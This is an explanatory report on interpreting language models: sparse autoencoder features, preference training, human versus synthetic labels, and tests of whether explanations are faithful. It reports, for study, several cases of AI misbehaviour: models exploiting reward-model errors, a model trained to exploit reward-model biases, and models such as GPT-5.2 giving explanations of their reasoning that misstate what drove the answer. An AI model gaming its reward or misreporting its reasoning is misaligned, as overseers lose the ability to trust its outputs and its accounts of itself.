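# Human feedback in explaining language models, and the mixing of human and synthetic data

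## Model internals, human feedback and synthetic data

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Anyone who has the model can inspect all of these calculations, but the numbers have no labels saying what they represent. An explanation states in ordinary language what a part of the model represents, or why the model behaved as it did. People can write explanations, check them, or provide the examples from which a model learns to write them. Human work is slow and expensive, so other language models now do much of it, and their text and labels end up mixed with those of people.

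### From activations to features

At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token it has read. This list, called an activation, is the model's internal state at that layer and token. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimates that each activation in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model, has over 10,000 numbers. Anthropic keeps the exact dimensions secret.

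A neuron is one unit in a layer and computes a single number for each token. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text because models represent a vast number of concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons. Each combination is a direction in the model's activations, and a direction that responds to some pattern in the text is called a feature.

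A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to find such directions. Researchers freeze the language model, run a large amount of text through it and collect the activations. They then train the SAE to approximate each activation as closely as possible by combining a few features from a large learned set.

Suppose the activation at the word "moon" in "he was over the moon" is (1.9, 1.0, 0.1, 2.4), and the SAE has learned twelve features, one with the direction (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) and another with the direction (0, 1, 0, 0). Three times the first plus one times the second gives (1.8, 1.0, 0, 2.4), which misses the original by 0.1 in two places. The other ten features are set to zero. Real SAEs do the same with longer lists. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with SAEs of 131,000 features on Gemma 2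 9B, an open model from Google. On average, 30 to 66 of those features were above zero at each token, depending on the layer, or at most about one in two thousand.

An SAE needs only unlabelled activations, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, points out. Its features therefore have numbers, such as feature 3 of 12, but no names. To name a feature, a person or another model reads the snippets of text on which its value is highest. The research group EleutherAI illustrates this with three snippets, in which the highlighted words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) prints the same snippets with the label "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

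That label could be false. The part about positive sentiment is wrong if the feature also responds to "kicked the bucket", and the label is too broad if the feature stays at zero on most cheerful idioms. A label can be plausible (convincing to a reader) without being faithful (accurate about what the model computes).

Reading snippets also shows only what accompanies a feature. To learn what the feature does, one has to intervene on the model's internal state, for instance by turning the feature up, and observe whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The two approaches can give different answers. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma that makes the model write words related to reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple pattern.

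Researchers have interpreted SAE features as representing concepts ranging from sadness to Rosalind Franklin, and in Claude 3 Sonnet just over half of London's 32 boroughs seem to have their own features. However, Feldhus and Kopf note negative results from 2025, in which SAEs did worse than linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to detect a concept chosen in advance. SAE features are one of several useful ways to break down an activation.

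### How people's judgements train a model

Most of the human judgement that goes into language models is used to train them rather than to explain them. The same training methods apply whenever someone trains a model to write explanations, so they need a short description.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. A model trained only on web text just continues text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised as recently as September 2026). To get a model that answers, developers show it prompts paired with good responses and train it to predict the responses token by token, excluding the prompts from the training loss. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, sets of about 10,000 human examples were state of the art. Lambert now considers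 around a million prompts sufficient, and finds that large synthetic sets work best on most tasks.

Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label indicating which is better. It relies on people finding it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Labellers often mark their preference on a scale of five or eight points, which developers commonly reduce to a binary choice before training. Because the label only compares the two responses, both may be wrong, with the preferred one less wrong than the other.

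Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those pairs to train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model altered to output a single score. Training pushes the score of each chosen response above that of its rejected partner. The difference between two scores gives the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring response, which is 50 per cent for a difference of zero and about 88 per cent for a difference of two. The language model then writes many responses to a range of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely. Because the score only approximates people's opinions, the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

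Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the model on the stored pairs, with a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. For each pair, it raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against their probabilities under the frozen copy. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round produce the largest corrections. DPO needs less compute and is far easier to run than RLHF, but it learns only from responses already in the dataset, whereas RLHF keeps generating and scoring new ones.

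### Four jobs for a person

*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) observes that people use "human-in-the-loop" broadly, though it often refers to training in which a system improves by taking human input. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives the everyday example of marking an email as spam, which feeds back into the filter. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that the usual definition, some human input at some level of the process, is too vague to mean anything in practice. A loop is a path that returns to its point of origin, and they find one in training, where a person's correction changes the system, but not in most deployed decision systems, where a person looks at an output and nothing returns to the system.

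Their complaint suggests a stricter definition: a procedure is human-in-the-loop if a person's judgement changes what the system does next, whether that judgement is a label, a rating, an example or an investigation. Reading an explanation and finding it sensible doesn't count if it has no effect on the system. Human involvement also doesn't guarantee a better result. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and there were some gains in creative ones.

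In explaining language models, people do four different jobs.

People can label features by reading the snippets and writing a phrase, as in the idiom example, but they can label only a small number. In EleutherAI's comparison of labellers, language models labelled 350 features and one of the researchers labelled 35. Paulo and colleagues later had human labels for 100 features, while the SAEs had more than a thousand times as many features.

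People can rate explanations written by another person or a model. Paulo and colleagues had people judge 81 explanations against snippets of text, on a four-point scale from "not related to the text" up to a full description of what the feature responds to. The researchers used these ratings to find out which automatic scoring methods agree with people, so the ratings influenced the pipeline through the choice of method. Ratings can also be used more directly, to discard bad explanations or to train the model that writes new ones.

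People can write or choose examples of good explanations. The idiom snippets with their finished label are one such example, placed in a labelling model's prompt before the new feature it has to describe. With thousands of such examples, developers can fine-tune a model to describe internals directly. Picking the best of ten drafts also provides an example, because the model learns to imitate the chosen draft.

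People can also investigate the model themselves. They form a guess, intervene on the model, and revise the guess. Feldhus and Kopf give the example of circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. In 2023 researchers worked out by hand how GPT-2 small, an early and tiny language model, picks out the recipient in a sentence such as "Mary and John had a book, and John gave it to...". People wrote the descriptions of what each component contributes.

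An investigator directs the work, unlike a person who labels, rates or writes examples for a pipeline. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) compare two cases. In the first, a video recommender decides what to show and people correct it. In the second, a doctor decides what to prescribe and gets a warning from software about a prescription. They would call the second case AI-in-the-loop. People who label, rate or write examples are like those who correct the recommender, because the pipeline sets the questions and uses their answers. An investigator with a set of AI tools is like the doctor. Natarajan and colleagues argue that the recommender can be judged by its accuracy, but that evaluating the doctor's case requires measuring the effect on the doctor's decisions. For an investigation, that means checking whether the investigator reached a true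 belief about the model.

Ordinary preference training is the most common form of human feedback, but it belongs to none of the four jobs. People who choose between two responses shape a model's behaviour without explaining it. A click on response B doesn't record whether the labeller chose it because it was clearer, longer or more flattering, and the reward model reduces thousands of these clicks to a score. Unlike an explanation, a click also contains no claim about the model's internals that could be false. The two kinds of feedback overlap when people compare two explanations and developers train on their choices. The labels are then preference data, and training on them can reward the explanation that reads better over the one that is correct.

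### Human data, synthetic data and the cases between

Human data is text or labels produced by people, while synthetic data is text or labels produced by a model. Lambert lists the ways models help make training data. They write new prompts from a few seeds, modify existing prompts, write and compare responses, and filter out the bad ones. An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs in place of a person. Its labels are also synthetic data and have their own errors.

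The definitions of human and synthetic data are simple, but many datasets fit both. It helps to consider separately where the text came from and who made the final decision about it.

| Case | Source of the text | Source of the label or final choice |
|---|---|---|
| A person compares two model responses | Model | Person |
| A person edits a model's draft | Model, then person | Person |
| A model rephrases a human text | Person, then model | Model |
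| A model labels human writing | Person | Model |
| A model applies principles that people wrote | Model | Model, on human instructions |

The top row is standard preference data, the "human feedback" of RLHF, and all of its text is synthetic. As an example of an edited draft, suppose a model proposes the label "idioms conveying positive sentiment" and a person who has seen "kicked the bucket" among the snippets deletes the last three words, leaving "idioms". If the label were classified by who wrote its words, it would count as synthetic data, even though a person's judgement made it right.

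A model that rephrases a person's question keeps the person's idea but replaces the wording, and possibly some of the meaning. In automatic feature labelling, a model labels human writing. It describes each feature using snippets of text that come largely from web pages.

The bottom row describes constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. A model also judges which of two responses fits a principle better. The individual labels are synthetic, but they all depend on a few pages written by people.

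Some preference labels come from how a pair of responses was produced, rather than from a person's or a model's judgement. Lambert describes asking a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g, and then asking for the poem without that condition. Developers pair both poems with the first request and label the first poem as the better response.

Knowing only that a dataset is called "human" or "synthetic" therefore tells one little about the explanations it will produce. One learns more by asking what human feedback adds to an explanation, what is gained and lost when synthetic data replaces or joins that feedback, and how to test the explanation against the model it describes. The test has to come first, because without one nobody can tell whether either kind of data has improved an explanation.

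## What it takes to check an explanation against the model

Suppose a company uses a language model to sort customers' emails into urgent and not urgent, and the model has learned to mark an email urgent whenever it contains an exclamation mark. It marks "My boiler is leaking and the kitchen floor is under water!" as urgent. When asked why, the model's explanation is that the damage is getting worse by the minute. This is plausible but not faithful, because the label depended on the exclamation mark. Most readers would reject the faithful explanation.

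Reading the two explanations again won't settle which is right. Deleting the exclamation mark and running the model again will. The tests below all work this way: someone derives a prediction from the explanation and checks whether the model bears it out. The prediction can be about which texts a feature responds to, what happens to the output when an internal state changes, or how the model will answer similar questions. (For a description of a whole activation, researchers can also try to rebuild the activation from the description.)

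### Why a rating can't measure faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to evaluate plausibility and faithfulness separately. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already knew how the model reasoned wouldn't need the explanation. When people rate an explanation's quality, they are therefore rating its plausibility, even if they were asked to rate its accuracy.

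For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject comparing explanations with the right answer to the task. An explanation must also account for the model's mistakes. If the email model marks "Thanks so much!" as urgent, any explanation that makes the decision sound reasonable is almost certainly wrong.

In their example of the harm, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They also point out that a system trained on explanations written by people learns to produce plausible text that isn't necessarily faithful. The same problem applies to every method that uses human examples to teach a model to explain.

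*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility, or whether an explanation helps someone reach their goal, as a third quality, separate from the other two. An explanation can be useful and entirely unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to highlight the words that were important to a decision. It actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, so they make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

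Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is much shorter than the calculation it describes, so it leaves things out and won't match the model's behaviour on some inputs. The exclamation-mark rule might predict 95 per cent of the email model's decisions but fail on emails in Spanish. A single counter-example shows only that an explanation isn't perfect, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that none will be. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs.

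### Does the feature respond to what the label names?

The observational test applies to labels for features and neurons. It treats a label as a claim that the feature or neuron is active on all the texts the label describes and no others.

Say researchers find a feature in the email model and label it "household emergencies". They write 20 sentences about household emergencies, and the feature is active on 12 of them. The label's precision, the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, is 0.6. Then they search a large collection of text for 20 passages that activate the feature, and only 5 describe a household emergency. The label's recall, the share of activating texts that fit the label, is 0.25. The second search would also show what the label missed, because the other 15 passages would be full of exclamation marks.

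Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ran this test on what was then the largest set of automatic explanations. Earlier that year, OpenAI researchers had used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activity from it. Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 per cent. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. To check for the opposite error, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 decided whether the explanation covered them. The researchers then checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 per cent valid, and threw out the wrong and ambiguous ones.

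The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, so the neurons were inactive on about a third of the texts that matched their explanations, and half of the texts that activated them didn't match. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. Explanations assigned to random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's explanations did capture something real about the neurons, but even the best were wrong about half the time. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence, inactive on "Thursday" in another, and active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

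Such labels got high scores because the original scoring used only ten texts per neuron, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The five top texts all contain "2000", so the label fits them. The mistake shows up only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance is about 0.5 per cent, so the half-wrong label gets a perfect score 99.5 per cent of the time. Among the 300 neurons, GPT-4's scores had almost no relation to F1 (a correlation of -0.1), although limiting the sample to high scores would weaken any correlation.

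A label can also be too vague to test. More than 30 per cent of the GPT-4 explanations contained the words "related to". It isn't clear whether a neuron for "pizza and related food items" should respond to mozzarella or lasagne. For "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", a tester must decide whether a question mark counts. The person or model making these decisions partly determines the score.

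The observational test can refute a label that is too broad, too narrow or about the wrong thing, but it can't show that the model uses the feature. For example, a model may have a feature that perfectly tracks whether an email is about plumbing, yet sort emails by punctuation alone.

### Does changing the state change the output?

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to intervene on its internal values. Suppose the explanation is that a certain neuron carries the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which a competent model completes with "2024". To test this, a researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", records the neuron's value, and substitutes it for the usual value when running the 2023 prompt. If the explanation is right, the model should now output "2001". If it still outputs "2024", the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

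Huang and colleagues tried this with numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, concepts that covered about 80,000 of the 300,000 explanations. Their tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing verbs to the past tense and naming capital cities. Changing a single neuron was unlikely to change an answer, so they replaced the values of whole groups. For each concept, they compared the neurons that GPT-4's explanations picked out with an equal number of random neurons, and with neurons whose activity best tracked the relevant words.

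On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random ones. They did better on numbers, but still far worse than neurons chosen because they tracked the words. Replacing all the neurons in these layers changed the model's answers on every task, so the layers did store the information. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons that best tracked the words accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. But the researchers found no task on which changing one neuron was enough.

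These figures come from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and researchers have since turned from neurons to features. The error rates don't carry over to newer labels, but the gap between the two tests still matters. The labels were much better than chance at predicting when neurons were active, but on most tasks they were no better than chance at finding neurons that affected the answer.

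Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report the best-known successful intervention on a larger model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have reached this answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

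The researchers traced which features contributed to the answer "Austin" and grouped those with similar meanings. The model appeared to work in two steps, with "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The researchers then suppressed each group in turn. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital almost unchanged, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When the features for naming a capital were suppressed, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

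They then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and identified a group of "California" features. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and turned on the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if the model has only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" and never mentioned California.

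The two-step explanation is still incomplete, because the trace also contained a shortcut directly from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the two-step reasoning. The trace is also a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the features in it belong to a replacement model, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes. Anthropic trained a second network, with 30 million features, to approximate the part of each layer that contains the neurons. The replacement model uses the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, without explaining them. It corrects the remaining mismatch on each prompt with error terms that nobody can interpret.

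Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, so their results are evidence about the real model. Their method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some internal effects will match the trace. They therefore give most weight to changes in the final output, such as the switch to "Sacramento". They report that their tracing gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they publish come from that quarter.

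A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break. Changing these features at the line break altered the last word of the poem, but the same change at any other token had no effect. A researcher who had tried only other tokens would have concluded that the features didn't matter.

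A successful intervention can also exaggerate a feature's importance. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that had learned in training to recommend chocolate in recipes and named it as the best ingredient for soup. Features for the biases of reward models contributed only weakly to this answer, and other pathways contributed more. Suppressing these features was still enough to change the answer to "vegetables". This showed that the features influenced the original answer, but not that they were the main reason for it.

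### Does the explanation help anyone predict the model?

Many explanations don't mention the model's internal states. "The damage is getting worse by the minute," for example, describes the email, so there is no feature to turn up or down to test it. Such an explanation can still be tested for simulatability, which is how much it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

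The observer sees the original input and the model's answer, and predicts the answer to a slightly different input, once without the explanation and once with it. Then the model answers the new input, and its answer decides whether the observer was right. Over many such inputs:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

The normalised version gives the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved. Suppose an observer predicts the email model's decisions on 20 similar emails and gets 12 right without an explanation, an accuracy of 0.6. After reading that exclamation marks determine the decisions, the observer gets 18 right, or 0.9. The gain is 0.3 out of a possible 0.4, so the normalised gain is 0.75. The plausible explanation about worsening damage instead leads the observer to expect "urgent" for every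 calmly worded emergency. Accuracy falls to 0.5, below the 0.6 achieved without an explanation, and the normalised gain is −0.25.

People can act as observers without running into the problem with ratings, because their predictions are scored against the model's behaviour and their opinion of the explanation doesn't count. Language models usually do the predicting, since measuring a small gain takes thousands of predictions.

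*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions and explained each answer. The questions came from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff leaving a company, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The related questions came from the same datasets and generally differed from the original in at most two details, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions and five language models as observers, some of which were also among the 18 tested.

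Every model's explanations helped, raising observers' average accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11 to 36.5 per cent. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. The gain varied by subject, from 6 per cent on the moral dilemmas to 43 per cent on diabetes. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because some models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Even a perfect observer of Qwen3-32B could have achieved a gain of only about 78 per cent, and the actual gain was 36 per cent.

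Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The rate was highest for very small models and roughly 6 to 9 per cent for the larger and commercial ones. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that when the numbers were equal it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. It spared the women both times, which observers could not have predicted from its stated principle. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

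An observer can, however, predict a model's behaviour without knowing its cause. Suppose the email model looks for exclamation marks, and customers who use them also tend to write in capitals. An observer who believes the model looks for capitals will still predict most of its decisions correctly. Questions that differ in only one or two details, as in this study, can separate many such rival causes, but not two internal processes that lead to the same answers. If a model's explanation is that it first works out the state and then recalls the capital, an observer will correctly predict "Sacramento" for Oakland, even if the model has memorised the capital for each city. Treating a correct prediction as proof of the explanation assumes that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the earlier work on faithfulness relied on this assumption,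 which is clearly false for the two ways of getting from Dallas to Austin.

A related worry is that any sensible explanation would help, whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The observers gained nearly as much as they did from the original explanations.

| Family of the model being predicted | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
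|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The researchers emphasise the difference, which is between 1.7 and 4.3 points and statistically clear in every family. They take it as evidence that models have some access to their own reasoning. But explanations from models with no such access achieved 88 to 95 per cent of the gain, so another capable model can work out most of what helps the observer from the question and the answer. The explanations could still be true. Models with similar training may well weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways, and one can then guess another's criteria correctly. The size of the gain is therefore weak evidence of whether a model is reporting its reasoning or making a good guess at it.

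How much that matters depends on the purpose. Good predictions are enough for someone who wants to know how a model would treat the next patient, even if the explanation behind them is only a good guess, but they are not enough for someone who wants to know whether the model is concealing its reasons. The models in this study had no obvious incentive to misreport, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold for a model that did. An average gain is also little reassurance where a single misleading explanation could be dangerous.

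### Checking an explanation claim by claim

A paragraph of explanation usually contains several claims, some true and some false. Two systems from 2026 split explanations into separate claims and check each claim, but against very different things.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built FAX, a system in which a language model explains the decisions of another program. Their main experiment tested it on three programs that play Crafter, an open-world game, and not on language models. One program was trained to look for diamonds, one to collect items and one to avoid attacking monsters.

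FAX first drafts an explanation and breaks it into claims, for example that the player made a stone pickaxe because it was trying to gather iron. It notes what each claim rests on and picks out those with weak support. For each of these, it plans a test that could prove the claim wrong, such as removing the iron from the game state and running the player again. If the player still makes the pickaxe, the claim fails, and FAX removes or rewrites it. FAX keeps the claims that survive, and either drops those it can't test or words them as uncertain.

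To score the finished explanations, the researchers had Qwen3-32B, the same language model that FAX used to write them, derive five predictions from each, and then ran the player to see which came true. Over 41 scenarios, FAX's explanations scored 0.46. The best alternative, a dashboard of raw analysis results, scored 0.20, and the same system without the checking step scored 0.17. When the language model reflected on its draft and revised it without running any tests, the score was 0.18. Qwen3-32B also graded the explanations for fluency, relevance and informative content, but the unchecked version did as well as FAX or slightly better, so these grades did not reflect the difference in accuracy.

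The comparison has some weaknesses. The predictions depend on the explanation, so an explanation that covers only a few simple behaviours may get easier predictions. FAX also ran the player more often than the unchecked version did, and Kim and colleagues had no control that made as many extra runs without targeting specific claims. They didn't test whether people could predict the player better after reading FAX's explanations. Checking also uses more tokens, about 38,700 per question compared with 14,900 without it.

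FAX lost its advantage on three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, where it was explaining simple classifiers. A language model with no access to the classifiers scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX, because the classifiers had mostly learned things that are general knowledge, such as that glucose matters for diabetes. When the researchers removed the most important factor from each classifier and retrained it, FAX scored 0.71 and the language model fell to either 0.68 or 0.60 (the paper gives both figures). Mayne and colleagues found their largest gains on one of the same datasets, the one about diabetes. Their formula subtracts what an observer can predict unaided, but an explanation can still produce a gain merely by reminding the observer of general knowledge.

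*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents ELIA, a web application that explains the 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo-2. Its charts show which input words influenced the output, which known tasks a prompt resembles internally, and how features combine to produce an answer. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, takes the charts as input and describes them in prose. Qwen then extracts the claims from its own description, and ELIA marks each as verified or contradicted.

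Of 667 claims, 628 (94 per cent) passed. The pass rate was 87 to 92 per cent for claims about input words and 96 to 98 per cent for claims about circuits. These figures measure something different from FAX's much lower 0.46, as the basis for each check shows.

| Claim | What decides whether it passes |
|---|---|
| FAX: the player made a pickaxe because it was trying to gather iron | The player's action in a game state without iron |
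| ELIA: a certain input word had an average influence of 0.17 | Stored results from the analysis of OLMo-2 |
| ELIA: layer 10 has a feature for country-related terms | A feature label that Qwen wrote earlier |
| ELIA: the most influential words were pivotal in shaping the text | Qwen's opinion |

Only the check in the top row reruns the explained program to test the claim. The comparison with stored results catches a misread chart, but not an error in the analysis behind it. The check on the feature in layer 10 compares Qwen's description with Qwen's own label, so it would pass even if the label were wrong.

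In the bottom row, Qwen judges itself. Eidt and Feldhus recognise the danger and restrict Qwen with fixed rules and settings that make its verdicts repeatable, but repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. In one of their examples, a claim about influential words passed with the comment that "the justification is plausible". In another, a claim about the early layers of OLMo-2 passed because it agreed with a general principle about early layers. Neither comment is evidence about how OLMo-2 handled that prompt.

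ELIA reports separate intervention experiments on OLMo-2. On a set of example prompts, removing the features and paths that the analysis had picked out changed the probability of the output much more than removing random ones. This supports the circuits but doesn't test the sentences that Qwen wrote about them.

Eidt and Feldhus also tried ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, who spent about an hour with it and answered three multiple-choice questions on each of the three types of analysis. Students with little experience of language models got 95 per cent right, those with some experience 98 per cent, and the most experienced 100 per cent. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant link between experience and score, and concluded that the explanations helped to close the gap. With only 18 people and nearly everyone close to full marks, the study could hardly have detected a link. It also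 reports no scores for students working without the explanations, and participants often asked the person running the session for help. The questions tested whether students understood the displays, so a student who believed a false claim about OLMo-2 in Qwen's text could still have scored full marks.

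## Labelling internal features with people and language models

A person will probably label a feature "mathematics" if the texts that activate it contain "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and "spelling mistakes" if they contain "freind", "adress" and "recieve". *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives both examples and explains why people can't label every feature this way. An SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, while researchers who inspect features by hand usually stop at around a hundred.

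The experts in their study needed 45 to 56 seconds per feature just to judge whether existing labels fitted. At a minute per feature, one person would need 273 hours for the smaller SAE and about 4,400 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, for the larger one. Even the larger SAE would cover only one layer of one model.

### Explain, simulate and score

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 for this work, producing the neuron labels that Huang and colleagues later tested. Other researchers have since applied the same three-step procedure to SAE features.

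The first step produces the label. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and looked for the texts on which a neuron was most active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4 received five 64-token excerpts, with the neuron's activity at each token converted to a whole number from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

In the second step, simulation, GPT-4 receives the description and some text, but not the neuron's real values, and predicts the value at each token. The third step calculates the correlation between the predictions and the real values. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they are unrelated.

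*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a more demanding score, based on intervention, that the researchers regarded as the gold standard. The researchers replace the neuron's real values with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL is running and measure how far its output shifts. They then repeat this with the neuron's average value, which carries no information about the text. If the simulated values shift the output by 0.02 and the average value shifts it by 0.05, the score is 1 − 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.6. This test took too much computation to run on every neuron, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute.

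Most of the labels scored badly. OpenAI's summary of the work reports scores of at least 0.8 for over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the researchers tried to explain larger models.

### How a wrong label gets a good score

Suppose a feature has the label "days of the week", and the simulator predicts its values on a six-token text.

| | We | closed | Monday | and | Tuesday | again |
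|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real value | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Predicted value | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The real values average 2.33 and the predicted values 2.67. To get the correlation, take each token's distance from the average in both rows, multiply the two distances, and add up the results for all six tokens, which gives 64.67. Then square the distances in each row and add them up. Here both rows happen to give 67.33. The correlation is:

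64.67 ÷ √(67.33 × 67.33) = 0.96

The simulator was slightly wrong about three tokens and still got an almost perfect score. Correlation also ignores scale, so predictions of (0, 0, 4, 0, 3, 0), each half the real value, would score exactly 1.

Suppose the feature actually responds only to working days. The labels "days of the week" and "working days" lead to the same predictions for this text, so both score 0.96. Telling them apart requires adding a text such as "We open on Saturday at nine", on which the feature stays at zero. If the simulator has the label "days of the week" and predicts 8 for "Saturday", its score over all twelve tokens falls to 0.72. With the label "working days", it predicts zeros for the added text and scores 0.97.

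Huang and colleagues' label "years 2000 and 2001" would get its perfect score for the same reason. EleutherAI has tried one remedy, testing a label on texts that activate similar features, because these texts are more likely to contain near misses such as "Saturday".

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence for feature labels. They call a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected texts that activate the feature. The evidence is moderate if the label correctly predicts which new texts activate the feature and which do not. Stronger evidence requires testing the label on near misses and showing that it distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

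### Scores that don't depend on the label

A simulator with no label can still get a positive correlation. In the twelve-token example, predicting 1 for every token about Monday and Tuesday's closure and 0 for every token about Saturday's opening gives a correlation of 0.44. These predictions require knowing which text activates the feature, but not which words in that text do.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the same trick works on OpenAI's published data. For each neuron, the files begin with the five texts that activate it most. Predicting activity at every token of those five texts, and none elsewhere, scored 0.227 on average over 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations, which used the labels, scored 0.160. GPT-4 couldn't have used this rule because it didn't know the order of the texts, and Chen thought of the rule only after seeing the data. Still,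 a label's score is little evidence of its quality if a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

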